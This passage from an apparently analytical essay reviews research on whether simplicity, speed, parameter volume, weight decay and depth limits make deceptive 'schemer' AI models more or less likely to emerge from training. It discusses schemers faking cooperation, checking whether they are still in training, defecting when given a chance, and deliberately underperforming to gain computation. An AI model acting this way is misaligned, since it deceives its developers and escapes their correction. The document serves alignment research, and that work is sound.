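To measure simplicity separately from probability, they used Lempel-Ziv complexity. This is based on a compression method that reads a string from left to right and counts the new patterns it meets. A string of 128 zeros scores very low and a typical series of coin tosses scores high. All the functions that came up often had low complexity, as expected from a theoretical bound:

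P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the approximate complexity of function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. The bound excludes functions that are both complex and common, but allows simple functions to be rare. Drawing the weights from other distributions hardly changed the result. Probability also correlated with other measures of simplicity, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function.

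This correlation doesn't prove that simplicity makes networks perform well on new examples. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by varying the strength of the bias towards simplicity. They used the same 128 inputs and a ten-layer network with a type of neuron for which the bias weakens as the random weights get larger. They drew 100 million settings of the weights at each scale.

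With small weights, a function's probability fell roughly as 2^−K. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so these effects cancelled, and the network was about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. With weights eight times larger, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. If the probability falls only as 2^−0.8K, for example, functions of complexity 100 are collectively 2^10, or about 1,000, times more likely than functions of complexity 50.

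Mingard, Rees and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the inputs until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. The network with the weaker bias did much worse than the other when the correct function was simple, and both did badly when it was complex. Multiplying the random-network prior by a measure of fit predicted the main trends in the complexity of the functions that training found. This agrees with Mingard and colleagues' earlier finding that gradient descent and random sampling produce similar functions in small classifiers.

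These experiments support a close link between volume and simplicity, but only when simplicity is measured by the Lempel-Ziv complexity of a function's outputs. That complexity can differ from the length of the shortest program that produces them, because some short programs produce outputs that look random, and the measure counts those as complex. It also can't isolate the part of a network that represents a goal, so the results don't show how much a change of goal would reduce the volume.

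### The volume around a trained network

Random sampling works when a function comes up often enough to count, which never happens for a large trained network. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead start from the trained weights and estimate how far the weights can move before the network's behaviour changes. They measure the change by the KL divergence between the original and altered networks' output probabilities, averaged over a set of inputs. The local volume is the probability that weights drawn at random from the distribution used to initialise the network can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line along which this divergence stays below a cutoff.

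The basic method picks random directions and measures the distance r to the edge of the region along each. In a network with n weights, volume grows as r^n, so with 3.4 million weights, a direction in which the edge is 1% further away adds about 10^14,700 times as much to the estimate. A random sample usually misses the directions in which the edge is furthest away, so the basic method badly underestimates the volume. Scherlis and Belrose sample more of the flatter directions, using information that common training algorithms already record, and then correct for the uneven sampling. Their estimate is still probably too low. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^m or more is at most one in 10^m.

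The estimated local volume for Pythia 31M, a small language model, is one in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, more than the roughly 1 billion needed to store its 31 million weights at 32 bits each. The absolute figure is therefore a poor guide to how simple the model is. Comparing the estimates for two networks is more useful, provided the errors are similar in both.

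Scherlis and Belrose used the method to test the volume hypothesis, which holds that volume is the main factor besides loss that determines which networks training produces. In its strong version, training draws from the Bayesian posterior, so two weight settings with the same prior density and the same loss are equally likely. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, because gradient descent moves quickly down steep slopes and slowly along gentle ones, which makes some settings within a valley likelier than others. The basin version allows this and only requires that the chance of ending in a low-loss region be proportional to the prior volume of the neighbourhood around it.

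They also give an equation that separates the contribution of volume from that of training. For two low-loss regions A and B,

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [volume of A / volume of B] + log [density in A / density in B]

Density is how much more often training ends at a typical point of the region than a random draw would. Under a restricted version of the hypothesis, the volume term is larger than the density term even at the end of training. That would be enough for the volume argument, because the larger term determines which region is more likely. If schemers had a 20-bit advantage in volume, gradient descent would have to favor intended-goal models by more than 20 bits to reverse it.

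Before giving their results, Scherlis and Belrose listed two predictions:

- Among networks with low training loss, those that do better on new examples should have larger local volumes.
- Local volume should usually shrink during training as the network learns more, with possible exceptions when it consolidates what it knows.

They tested the first prediction on an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one copy normally and "poisoned" another by also rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned copy did well on its ordinary training images but badly on new ones, and its local volume was smaller, as predicted. The difference in volume was visible even on ordinary training images, where the two copies behaved alike.

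The second prediction held too. Pythia's local volume dropped rapidly at first and then smoothly. The poisoned classifier had a larger volume than the normal one for much of training, and fell below it at around 30,000 steps, when its performance on new images began to diverge sharply. Scherlis and Belrose attribute the larger volume to the poisoning, which slowed the network's learning early on.

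They call the results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis and say that no specific version is confirmed, which is a fair reading. The poisoned network shows that a solution that generalises badly can occupy less volume, but its developers used an extra training objective to push it towards that solution. To test whether volume determines which solution training reaches, researchers would have to estimate the volumes of several solutions and compare them with how often ordinary training reaches each.

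### When volume favours the more complicated function

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, studies Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings can produce the same function. It describes volume with the learning coefficient, usually written λ. Let V(c) be the volume of the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within c of the solution's own loss. As c shrinks towards zero,

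V(c) ≈ constant × c^λ

up to factors that change more slowly. Suppose a network has two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below c form a disc of area πc, so λ = 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight is free and the settings form a strip of width 2√c, so λ = 1/2. When we make the permitted loss 100 times smaller, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100 and the strip by a factor of 10. A lower coefficient therefore means more volume at small tolerances.

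The learning coefficient has a direct connection to description length. Urdshals (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proves that one can encode a model and its data together in such a way that, as the data grow, the number of extra bits depends on the coefficient. But the coefficient gives only the rate at which the cost rises. In bits,

−log₂ V(c) ≈ λ log₂(1/c) + constant

so each halving of the permitted loss costs λ bits, on top of a fixed cost. Suppose solution A has λ = 10 and a fixed cost of 50 bits, while solution B has λ = 12 and no fixed cost. After 10 halvings, A costs 150 bits and B costs 120. After 40 halvings, A costs 450 and B costs 480. Which solution has more volume can depend on how precisely we require it to match.

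Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function at all. Skalse's example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials, in which the coefficient of each higher power is a product of more parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The only training example is the point (1, 1). The constant function 1 and x⁴ both pass through it. The constant is intuitively simpler, but Skalse says that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, because we can change the parameters in more directions without changing the function.

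Murfet wasn't sure that this particular learner has the property, and a count of the free directions supports the doubt. Each function fixes five coefficients, which leaves ten directions free in both cases. But Murfet agreed that some learner must have the property, and it is easy to construct one with a single weight w:

f(x) = x⁴ + w³(1 − x⁴)

Every value of w gives a curve through (1, 1). The function is x⁴ at w = 0 and the constant 1 at w = 1. The value of w³ stays within 0.001 of 0 for any w from −0.1 to 0.1, a range of 0.2. It stays within 0.001 of 1 over a range of only about 0.0007. The more complicated function, x⁴, therefore has around 300 times the volume of the constant. With squared error as the loss, the learning coefficient is 1/6 for x⁴ and 1/2 for the constant.

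The mathematics of volume doesn't by itself favour simplicity, because the result depends on how weights map to functions. Skalse accepts that neural networks probably differ from the polynomial learner, and that in them a low learning coefficient almost certainly goes with simplicity. The evidence for this comes from studies of how weights map to functions in real networks, like those of Valle Pérez and colleagues, so the relationship might not hold for an architecture that nobody has examined.

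### Functions that training does not find

Volume and simplicity can also agree and still fail to predict what training finds. A pseudorandom function has a short program containing a secret key, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. A network with the key in its weights can compute the function, so the function has some parameter volume. If it has 2^−500 of the total volume, a Bayesian learner would need somewhat more than 500 examples to identify it, because each example eliminates about half of the unrelated functions.

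Gradient descent will practically never find this function. By definition, no efficient procedure can distinguish its outputs from chance without the key, and a training run that learned to predict them would be such a procedure. In Scherlis and Belrose's equation, the function has a reasonable volume and an extremely low density.

Parity functions are a simpler example. A short program can compute whether the number of 1s among certain inputs is odd. *LLM-ERM* (2025) proves that, for families like this, gradient-based training may need exponentially many examples or steps to do noticeably better than chance. A search through all short programs would need few examples, though its computing time would grow exponentially with program length. As in the previous example, small changes to the weights give almost no sign of whether the network is getting closer to the answer.

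A goal is probably easier to find than a secret key. But training may still reach schemers less often than their volume suggests if small steps towards scheming don't improve training results, and scheming helps only once the model has a long-term goal, an understanding of its training and a plan that connects them.

### Why behaviour in training is not enough

Even where volume predicts what training finds, we have to choose the inputs on which two models must match to count as the same. Suppose intended-goal models fill 2^−300 of weight space, schemers fill 2^−290, and all of them behave identically in training. If we compare models only by their training behaviour, they all fall in one region. We then get a total volume of about 2^−290 whichever model we start from, and can't tell that schemers fill 1,024 times as much of the space as intended-goal models. To separate the two groups, we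 need to include inputs on which they act differently.

In their experiments on small classifiers, Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same function if they agree on the training and test examples, even if they differ elsewhere. The usual learning coefficient also ignores differences outside the training distribution, because it depends on average loss over that distribution. Bushnaq's C instead requires a match on every input, or at least on every input the model might receive.

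Local volume is a partial exception, because it depends on a model's position in weight space as well as its behavior. The poisoned classifier had a smaller local volume than the normal one even on images where the two behaved alike. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates could eventually help detect scheming. Nobody has shown that this works for models with different goals, and a small volume could have many other causes.

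Correct measurements of the same schemer's local volume can also differ greatly depending on the inputs used, because the inputs determine which goals the volume includes. In training, a schemer whose goal is paperclips behaves like one whose goal is staples, so the weights that determine the goal can vary without changing its behaviour. The volume measured on training inputs can therefore include schemers with many other goals, as in the counting argument. On inputs where the schemers would act on their goals, changing those weights would change behaviour, so the volume includes only schemers with the same goal.

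## What stronger weight decay should change

Weight decay is one of the easiest parts of training to vary in an experiment because developers set its strength with a single number. Predicting how stronger weight decay should change a model's learned goal is harder. The simplicity, speed and volume arguments lead to different predictions, and the simplicity argument leads to a prediction only if networks with small weights also have short descriptions.

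### The penalty as a prior

With weight decay, training minimises

training loss + (α/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights (the squared norm) and the coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty. Take two solutions that fit the training data equally well, with squared norms of 100 and 120. If α is 0.01, their penalties are 0.5 and 0.6, a gap of 0.1. If α is 0.1, the penalties are 5 and 6 and the gap is 1.0.

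When the loss is the negative log probability of the training data, adding this penalty has the same effect as starting from a prior whose density is proportional to

exp(−(α/2)‖w‖²)

This prior is a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero, with a variance of 1/α for each weight. When α is 0.01, the density at the smaller solution is e^0.1, or about 1.1, times the density at the larger one. When α is 0.1, it is about 2.7 times as high. Developers usually average the loss over the training examples instead of adding it up, in which case the log odds must be multiplied by the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, a penalty gap of 0.1 gives log odds of 100. The strength of the prior therefore depends on the number of examples as well as the coefficient.

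The Bayesian reading is also only approximate for large models. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) notes that developers usually train these models with "decoupled" weight decay, which breaks the classical interpretation because it shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss.

### What each argument predicts

**Simplicity.** Stronger weight decay should help the shorter goal if shorter goals also need smaller weights. Suppose each extra bit of a goal's description adds c to the smallest squared norm that a network with that goal can have. A schemer's goal that is K_I − K_S bits shorter than the intended goal then lowers the penalty by

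(α/2) × c × (K_I − K_S)

Multiplying the weight decay coefficient by ten multiplies this advantage by ten. But if c is zero, weight decay gives the shorter goal no advantage, and if c is negative, it favors the longer one.

**Volume.** The odds should shift because a larger α makes the Gaussian narrower, which changes the probability of every region of weight space. Scherlis and Belrose show that a region's description length under a Gaussian depends on its ordinary volume and its average distance from the origin.

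This shift can go against the norm penalty. Suppose solution A needs particular values for 5 weights and has a squared norm of 100, while solution B needs particular values for 6 weights and has a squared norm of 120. All the other weights are free. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 moves the log odds towards A by

(0.1 − 0.01)/2 × 20 = 0.9

because B is further from the origin. But the narrower Gaussian also leaves less room for free weights to vary, and A has one more free weight than B. That moves the log odds towards B by ½ ln 10, or about 1.15. Overall, stronger weight decay has helped B, the solution with the larger norm, by 0.25.

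**Speed.** Stronger weight decay should not directly favour faster or slower computations, because the penalty doesn't depend on how many steps a computation takes. It may have an indirect effect, however. A network that has to multiply a signal by 100 can use one weight of 100, with a squared norm of 10,000, or two weights of 10 in successive layers, with a squared norm of 200. Weight decay favours the two-layer option, which is slower.

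### Whether small weights mean short descriptions

The simplicity prediction holds exactly in a network simple enough to read as a logical formula. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard's Oxford doctoral thesis (2025), studies two-layer networks whose first-layer weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron checks a list of conditions, such as "x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0", and the output neuron checks whether any of the lists is satisfied. Together they form a logical formula with one condition for each non-zero first-layer weight. The smallest squared norm the first layer can have when the network computes a given function is therefore the length of the shortest such formula for that function.

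Mingard trained these networks on functions of seven binary inputs, with α at 0 or 0.01. The main algorithm proposed random changes to the weights and accepted or rejected them according to the loss and the penalty, instead of using gradient descent. One target was the parity of four of the inputs, meaning whether the number of 1s among them is odd. The network found a fairly sparse approximation without weight decay, but with it the network got every test example right and found the shortest formula exactly.

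The benefit disappeared for the parity of five or more inputs. The shortest formula for the parity of k inputs has k × 2^(k−1) conditions, which is 32 for four inputs and 448 for seven. Small weights in this network therefore correspond to short formulas of one particular kind, and parity functions can need a very large norm even though their programs are short.

The size of the effect is less clear than its direction. Mingard estimates that weight decay multiplies a function's probability by e^(−αK), where K is the length of its shortest formula. With α at 0.01, 100 extra conditions would make a function only 2.7 times less likely, which seems too little to explain the improvement in the experiments. The estimate assumes that the smallest network for each function accounts for most of its probability, which may be a poor approximation when the penalty is weak.

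Musat connects norm to programs in general. The result concerns looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can therefore carry out any computation, given enough steps and memory. Their weights must be multiples of some fixed smallest size δ. For a function whose shortest program has K bits, the smallest squared norm satisfies

smallest ‖w‖² / δ² ≈ K / log₂ K

and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K grows. The logarithm appears because most of the information is in which weights are non-zero. Specifying the position of one non-zero weight in a large network takes about log₂ K bits, so each such weight can store about that many bits of the program. For a program of about a million bits, the formula gives roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

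This is the best theoretical support for the norm premise, but it may not apply to differences as small as those between goals. If Carlsmith is right that a schemer's simpler goal saves at most about 50 bits, then in a model with a billion-bit description the formula gives a saving equal to one or two of the smallest possible weights. The theorem is exact only in the limit, so its error could easily be larger than this saving.

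The theorem also applies only to the network with the smallest norm. Musat gives a partial negative answer to whether random weights would favour short programs too. If the weights of ever larger looped networks are drawn independently from any one distribution, either almost none of the networks have a small norm or almost none ever produce an output. So the theorem supports the simplicity argument in its shortest-member form but not the volume argument. Musat leaves open whether random networks with large norms favour short programs.

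For networks that pass data through their layers only once, the closest result concerns circuit size. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proves that a certain measure of a network's weights limits the size of the circuit needed to approximate what the network computes. Minimising this measure can produce a circuit whose size is the square of the smallest possible, so where 1,000 components would be enough, the guarantee allows a million. The measure also differs from ordinary weight decay, because it weights each parameter by its effect on the output and doesn't square it. If weight decay does favour small circuits in these networks, it will also penalise long computations, as volume may do on Bushnaq's account, so its effect will be hard to attribute to simplicity alone.

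### Circuit efficiency

The evidence that weight decay selects between solutions in networks trained by gradient descent comes mostly from grokking, the delayed switch from memorising examples to solving the task. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. They proposed that two circuits compete, one that memorises the examples and one that does the addition. A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with small weights. The memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, but the addition circuit does not, so above some critical number of examples the addition circuit should be more efficient. Weight decay would then gradually shift the network towards it.

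Varma and colleagues tested four predictions:

- **Efficiency.** Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed a larger norm for the same confidence as the number of examples grew. Networks that had learned to add did not.
- **Ungrokking.** When a network that could already add continued training on a small enough subset of the examples, it went back to memorising them. Test accuracy fell sharply around a particular subset size.
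- **Strength of weight decay.** The accuracy after ungrokking was the same however strong the weight decay was.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, some networks should end up with a mixture of both circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs settled at middling test accuracy.

The result on strength conflicts with a simple reading of weight decay as a prior. Multiplying α by ten multiplies both circuits' penalties by ten and leaves their order unchanged. If training finds the solution with the lowest total, any positive coefficient will select the smaller of two solutions that fit equally well, and a larger coefficient will only select it faster. If training instead draws from a Bayesian posterior, the log odds in favor of the smaller solution should grow with α. A comparison of weak and strong weight decay could therefore show no change in the learned goal even though weight decay had determined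 it, so it would be better to compare against runs with no weight decay.

But removing weight decay may not remove the preference for small weights. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that grokking can happen without weight decay, and suggested that gradient descent has a similar bias. Later experiments give mixed evidence on the role of the norm itself. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalised without weight decay while their norm kept rising. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports grokking with other penalties, including one on the sum of the weights' absolute values. However, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width started to generalise at nearly the same norm, with a standard deviation of about 15% of the mean.

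A rising norm shows that generalisation doesn't require the norm to fall. It doesn't refute the claim about efficiency, which compares circuits at equal confidence, because a network's confidence can rise too. Weight decay may also help for reasons unrelated to choosing between circuits. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and stops the network from reducing its loss merely by scaling up its outputs.

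### Two opposite predictions about schemers

Even if small norm tracked short description perfectly, we could not tell from the simplicity argument whether weight decay favours schemers. Mallen and Shlegeris give reasons for both answers in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). A general motive like scheming can produce good behaviour in every context, so it may take fewer parameters than a collection of specific motives. But a schemer also has circuitry for circumstances that never arise in training, such as a real chance to stop cooperating, and a network without that circuitry would be simpler. They point out that "simplicity" in this debate usually refers to the goal alone, not to all the weights involved in pursuing it.

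Weight decay applies to all the weights. Let G be the squared norm that a schemer saves by having a shorter goal and M the squared norm of the machinery that only a schemer needs. Then

schemer's penalty − intended-goal model's penalty = (α/2)(M − G)

If G is 5 and M is 8, a coefficient of 0.1 puts the schemer at a disadvantage of 0.15. Swapping the two numbers gives it an advantage of 0.15. Stronger weight decay widens the gap in either case but can't reverse it. Someone who hasn't estimated M and G beforehand could explain either outcome as an effect of simplicity.

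The case for deletion is that nothing opposes the decay of a weight that never affects the training loss. With decoupled weight decay of strength α and a learning rate η, each step multiplies such a weight by 1 − ηα. If η is 0.001, the weight keeps about 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps when α is 0.01, but only about 0.005% when α is 0.1. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) uses a similar calculation to estimate how much of each early update survives in the final weights of large models. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also concludes that weight decay makes inactive or weakly contributing features fade.

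How much disappears depends on the algorithm as well as the coefficient. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that 24% of the units in part of a 30-million-parameter language model ended up almost unused when the penalty was part of the loss and the optimiser was Adam. Adam is a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight. With decoupled weight decay, the figure was 0.9%. Changing the optimiser could therefore affect whether any machinery for defection survives, even if α stays the same.

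The main objection is that a schemer may not keep such machinery in separate weights. In the comments on *Training Trace Priors*, a forum post about penalising parts of a model that training never activates, a reader suggested weight decay as a "use it or lose it" remedy. The post's author replied that a model could involve every weight in some way. For example, the network might work like an interpreter, with many similar units that each execute one line of an internal program. The line that checks whether the model is still in training might run on a different unit each time, and those units would all do useful work as well. The reader answered that weight decay would also penalise whatever moved the check around, and saw no reason why training would build it. The author responded that an interpreter with loops could be useful for ordinary tasks, and that the check would then move without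 any special machinery.

Another reader argued that new behaviour doesn't require unused parts, because a network that has only seen sums like 3 + 7 may correctly answer 10 + 2 with the same algorithm. This fits Hubinger's view that a schemer can work out what to do each time it needs to. If general planning ability and a long-term goal are enough to produce defection when an opportunity arises, M is close to zero and weight decay has almost nothing to delete.

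Training can even protect the weights that a model uses to check whether it is in training. If the model cooperates by default and defects only when the check gives a signal, losing a check that stays silent in training does not raise the loss, so weight decay can remove it. If the model defects by default and the check stops it from defecting in training, shrinking the check would cause bad behaviour there and raise the loss. The deletion argument is therefore most convincing for a separate trigger that stays silent throughout training, and least convincing for a capable planner that reasons about its situation on every input.

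### When weight decay acts as a learning rate

If an experiment found that changing weight decay changed the learned goal, the result would still be confounded, because weight decay can shrink a network's weights without making the function it computes any simpler. Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard size. If we multiply all the weights just before such a layer by ten, the layer cancels the change and the network computes the same function. The norm of those weights therefore doesn't measure how complex the function is.

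It does affect how fast they change. With plain gradient descent, halving these weights doubles the gradient, so each step changes them four times as much relative to their size. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) describes this as a change in the effective learning rate. In experiments reported in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), normalisation without weight decay reduced the effective learning rate by a factor of 10 over the first 50 passes through the data, while weight decay kept it roughly constant. The schedule of effective learning rates explained nearly all of weight decay's improvement on new examples.

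Normalisation doesn't cancel the penalty in every layer. *FixNorm* (2021) points out that a typical classifier has no normalisation after its final layer, and that weight decay there makes a clear difference. But *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) found that stronger weight decay shrank the weights much more in layers where their scale had no effect on the function than in the final layer. A large fall in the total norm might therefore come mostly from layers where the norm doesn't measure simplicity.

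To separate the two effects, an experimenter could train one set of models with stronger weight decay and another with the original weight decay but a learning rate adjusted to match the first set's effective learning rate throughout training. If both sets learned the same new goal, the learning rate would be enough to explain the change. If only the first set did, the weight norm would be a more likely explanation. The experimenter could also vary weight decay only in layers without normalisation, but this would leave most of the network's weights out of the test.

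In large models, weight decay may act mainly by changing how training proceeds. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko et al., 2023) concludes that weight decay is never useful as an explicit penalty on complexity, in image classifiers or in language models, and helps by changing the dynamics of training. That conclusion is about performance, so weight decay could still affect which goal a model learns when several fit the data equally well. But the paper's result is a reason to rule out the learning-rate explanation first.

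It also matters when in training the weight decay is applied. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that language models trained with stronger weight decay in the first phase, when they learn to predict text, improved more from later training on specific tasks. If developers then train such a model on human approval, it may adopt a different goal simply because the later training changes it more. A test of the simplicity argument would therefore have to keep weight decay fixed in the first phase and vary it only while the model learns its goal.

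## What limits on depth and running time should change

The predictions of the speed and simplicity arguments differ most clearly when developers limit computation. If the speed argument is right, tighter limits on running time should make schemers less likely. The simplicity argument implies that the odds shouldn't change as long as schemers and non-schemers can both still finish in time.

### Caps, penalties and averages

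Developers can limit running time with a hard cap, which sets a maximum number of steps but doesn't penalise steps within it, or with a soft penalty, which applies to every step. In a transformer, the number of layers caps the serial steps the network can take for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can take more steps by writing more tokens, and developers can penalise those tokens in reinforcement learning.

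Suppose a schemer needs 10 more steps than an intended-goal model on every task, and the cap is 100 steps. If a task takes the intended-goal model 20 steps, the schemer needs 30 and finishes well under the cap. If a task takes it 95 steps, the schemer needs 105 and fails. So the cap only works against schemers if training includes tasks on which the intended-goal model nearly reaches the cap.

This is why *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, a forum post from July 2022, distinguishes two speed priors. Given two equally good programs, a "max" speed prior favours the one with less computation available on any input, while an average-case speed prior favours the one that uses less on average over the training tasks. The post argues for the average-case version because it also counts extra steps on easy tasks.

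Hubinger thought an average-case prior could help, but in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* he predicted that it would make deception depend on the input rather than eliminate it. Deception is extra computation when there is a short, direct route to the answer, but it may be the easiest approach when the model has to do a lot of complex reasoning anyway.

This prediction needs an assumption about how the penalty per step varies. If every step is penalised equally, ten extra steps add the same penalty on a hard input as on an easy one. If the penalty depends on the proportional increase, ten extra steps add 50% to a task of 20 steps but only 1% to a task of 1,000, so scheming should survive mainly on hard inputs. Under a cap, it should survive mainly on easy inputs, where there is time to spare. An experimenter could therefore train one set of models under a cap and another under an average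 penalty, and check whether bad behaviour appears on different inputs.

The July 2022 post describes how to impose each limit. For a cap, developers let a network run repeatedly on its own output, starting with a few passes and adding more until it performs well. For an average penalty, they attach outputs to the intermediate layers and penalise late answers, so that the network learns to stop early. The post warns that a model that was already deceptive could deliberately do badly in the early layers to get more time.

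### Levin's measure

A prior that counted only running time would be useless. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger points out that a strong enough preference for speed favours a lookup table, which stores every training answer and has nothing to offer on a new input. A workable prior also has to count length. The standard way to combine the two is Levin's measure, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

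cost of a program = length in bits + log₂(running time in steps)

Doubling a program's running time adds as much to its penalty as one extra bit of length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a penalty of 30, and a 25-bit program that runs for 8 steps has a penalty of 28. If each extra point of penalty halves a program's probability, the longer, faster program is four times as likely.

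The logarithm reflects how long a search for the program would take. Suppose a computer runs all programs side by side and gives each L-bit program a fraction 2^−L of its time. An L-bit program that needs t steps then finishes after about 2^L × t total steps. The base-2 logarithm of this number is L + log₂ t.

*The Speed Prior* (Schmidhuber, 2002) turned the same idea into a probability distribution. The distribution halves a program's weight whenever the running time doubles, and a computer can calculate its predictions, unlike those of Solomonoff induction. Writers on AI safety use "speed prior" more loosely, for any prior that penalises computation. Hubinger uses it to include priors that count the depth of a circuit or its total number of components. These priors can differ on how likely schemers are, because they penalise a step of computation by different amounts.

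### The price of ten extra steps

Carlsmith estimates that a schemer's extra reasoning uses 0.1% of its computation. He assumes a network with 1,000 layers that takes fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input. He also assumes that a schemer needs at least ten steps to decide to perform well in training, and that it can't start on the task until it has finished them. The 0.1% is 1,000 times the 0.0001% of parameters that a simpler goal could save, and he would find it strange if that saving outweighed the extra computation.

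But these are percentages of different things, so the comparison works only if 1% of the steps matters about as much in training as 1% of the parameters. In a trillion-parameter network, 0.1% of the parameters is a billion, so each of the ten steps would have to matter as much as 100 million parameters.

An exchange rate makes such assumptions explicit. It is the number of bits of description length that one extra step is taken to cost. If the schemer's goal is K_I − K_S bits shorter, its reasoning takes Δt extra steps and the exchange rate is r, then

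log prior odds in favour of the schemer = (K_I − K_S) − r × Δt

With Δt at 10 and the saving at 50 bits, the most that Carlsmith's estimate of pointer length allows, the two sides balance when r is 5 bits a step. Levin's measure makes the ten steps far cheaper than that. Going from 9,990 steps to 10,000 costs

log₂(10,000 / 9,990) ≈ 0.0014 bits

To lose 50 bits under Levin's measure, the schemer would have to be 2^50 times slower than the intended-goal model.

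| Price of a step | Cost of ten steps | Favoured model |
|---|---|---|
| Levin's measure, at about 10,000 steps | 0.0014 bits | Schemer, by almost 50 bits |
| 1 bit | 10 bits | Schemer, by 40 bits |
| 5 bits | 50 bits | Neither |
| 10 bits | 100 bits | Intended-goal model, by 50 bits |
| 100 million bits (equal percentages, one bit per parameter) | 1 billion bits | Intended-goal model, by about 1 billion bits |

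The lowest and highest values in the table differ by a factor of almost a trillion, and we can't tell from the speed argument which is right. Even if schemers are slower and have simpler goals, we can't tell from those two facts alone which model to expect.

Carlsmith warns that his calculation may not apply to models with loops or memory, or to models that can do the schemer's reasoning in parallel with the task. In a wide network, a separate group of neurons could do that reasoning while the rest worked on the task. Δt would then be close to zero, so a limit on depth would hardly affect the schemer.

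One proposal in *Musings on the Speed Prior* is a prior that counts the components of a circuit. It doesn't require choosing an exchange rate between description length and computation, because each extra component adds to both. Hubinger knew of no reason why this balance would or wouldn't favour honest models.

### Shavit's case for a tuned mix

In 2022, the researcher Yonadav Shavit argued that a suitable mix of speed and simplicity would favour intended-goal models. Shavit compared three simple programs:

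- **An intended-goal model** stores a good approximation of the developers' goal and pursues it directly.
- **A schemer that reasons** stores only a short goal of its own. On every input it has to work out that it should do well in training, and then what the developers want.
- **A schemer that checks** stores both goals, along with a test for whether it is still in training.

The schemer that checks is both longer and slower than the intended-goal model, because it stores everything that model does and also has a second goal and a test to run. Shavit concluded that the prior alone would not produce such a schemer, though the path training took could still lead to one.

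The schemer that reasons is shorter than the intended-goal model but slower. Suppose the developers' goal takes C bits to store and T steps to work out. At an exchange rate of r, this schemer can only be favoured if

C > r × T

This condition leaves out the schemer's other work, such as storing its own goal and planning for the world outside training, all of which counts against the schemer.

Shavit guessed that storing a fact usually takes fewer resources than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider several wrong answers. Chess programs offer some support. Programmers keep finding better rules of thumb to store in them, and a program that lacks a few years of these improvements needs exponentially more computing power to play as well. This shows that stored knowledge can replace a great deal of search, but not how strongly gradient descent penalizes either one. Shavit called the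 intuition vague and suggested measuring the trade-off between storage and search in existing models.

To make speed matter in practice, Shavit proposed starting with a few passes through the network per action and slowly adding more until the model performs well. Any successful schemer has to do the same work on the task as a model with the intended goal, plus its own reasoning about scheming, so the intended-goal model should succeed first.

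*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* notes that the size of the increments matters. In Carlsmith's example, an extra pass adds up to 10,000 steps, a thousand times the extra steps the schemer needs, so the schemer and the intended-goal model would usually become possible at the same time. Adding one layer at a time would add about ten steps, an increment just small enough to let the intended-goal model succeed first.

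Critics raised several objections, and some of them also affect the speed argument without any tuning.

**Working out the developers' goal may take no extra time.** A reader argued that a competent model has to understand what the developers want in order to do the task, so T is close to zero. Shavit replied that an intended-goal model could then need less storage too. Its goal could be "find out what is wanted here and do it", which is simpler than wanting something else and doing what is wanted as a means to it. The reader answered that "I want X" is shorter still. If T is close to zero, speed doesn't favor either goal, and the comparison again depends on the lengths of the pointers.

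**A model with memory can avoid repeating its reasoning.** Shavit accepted that the argument fails when a model can keep its conclusions from one episode to the next, and recommended against building such models. A similar problem arises within a single long task. If an agent spends ten steps deciding to cooperate, writes the decision down and then works for a million steps, the decision takes up 0.001% of its computation.

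**Fast searches may find simple programs.** Some models may solve a new problem by searching for an algorithm. Hubinger argues that the quickest search can stop at the first algorithm that works, which is likely to be short, rather than look for the fastest one. A speed prior over networks could therefore act as a simplicity prior over the algorithms they find. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* raises the same objection to the claim that a sharp speed prior would "squeeze out" deceptive reasoning. Hubinger admits that a simplicity prior has a similar weakness, because the simplest search procedure might not look for the simplest algorithm.

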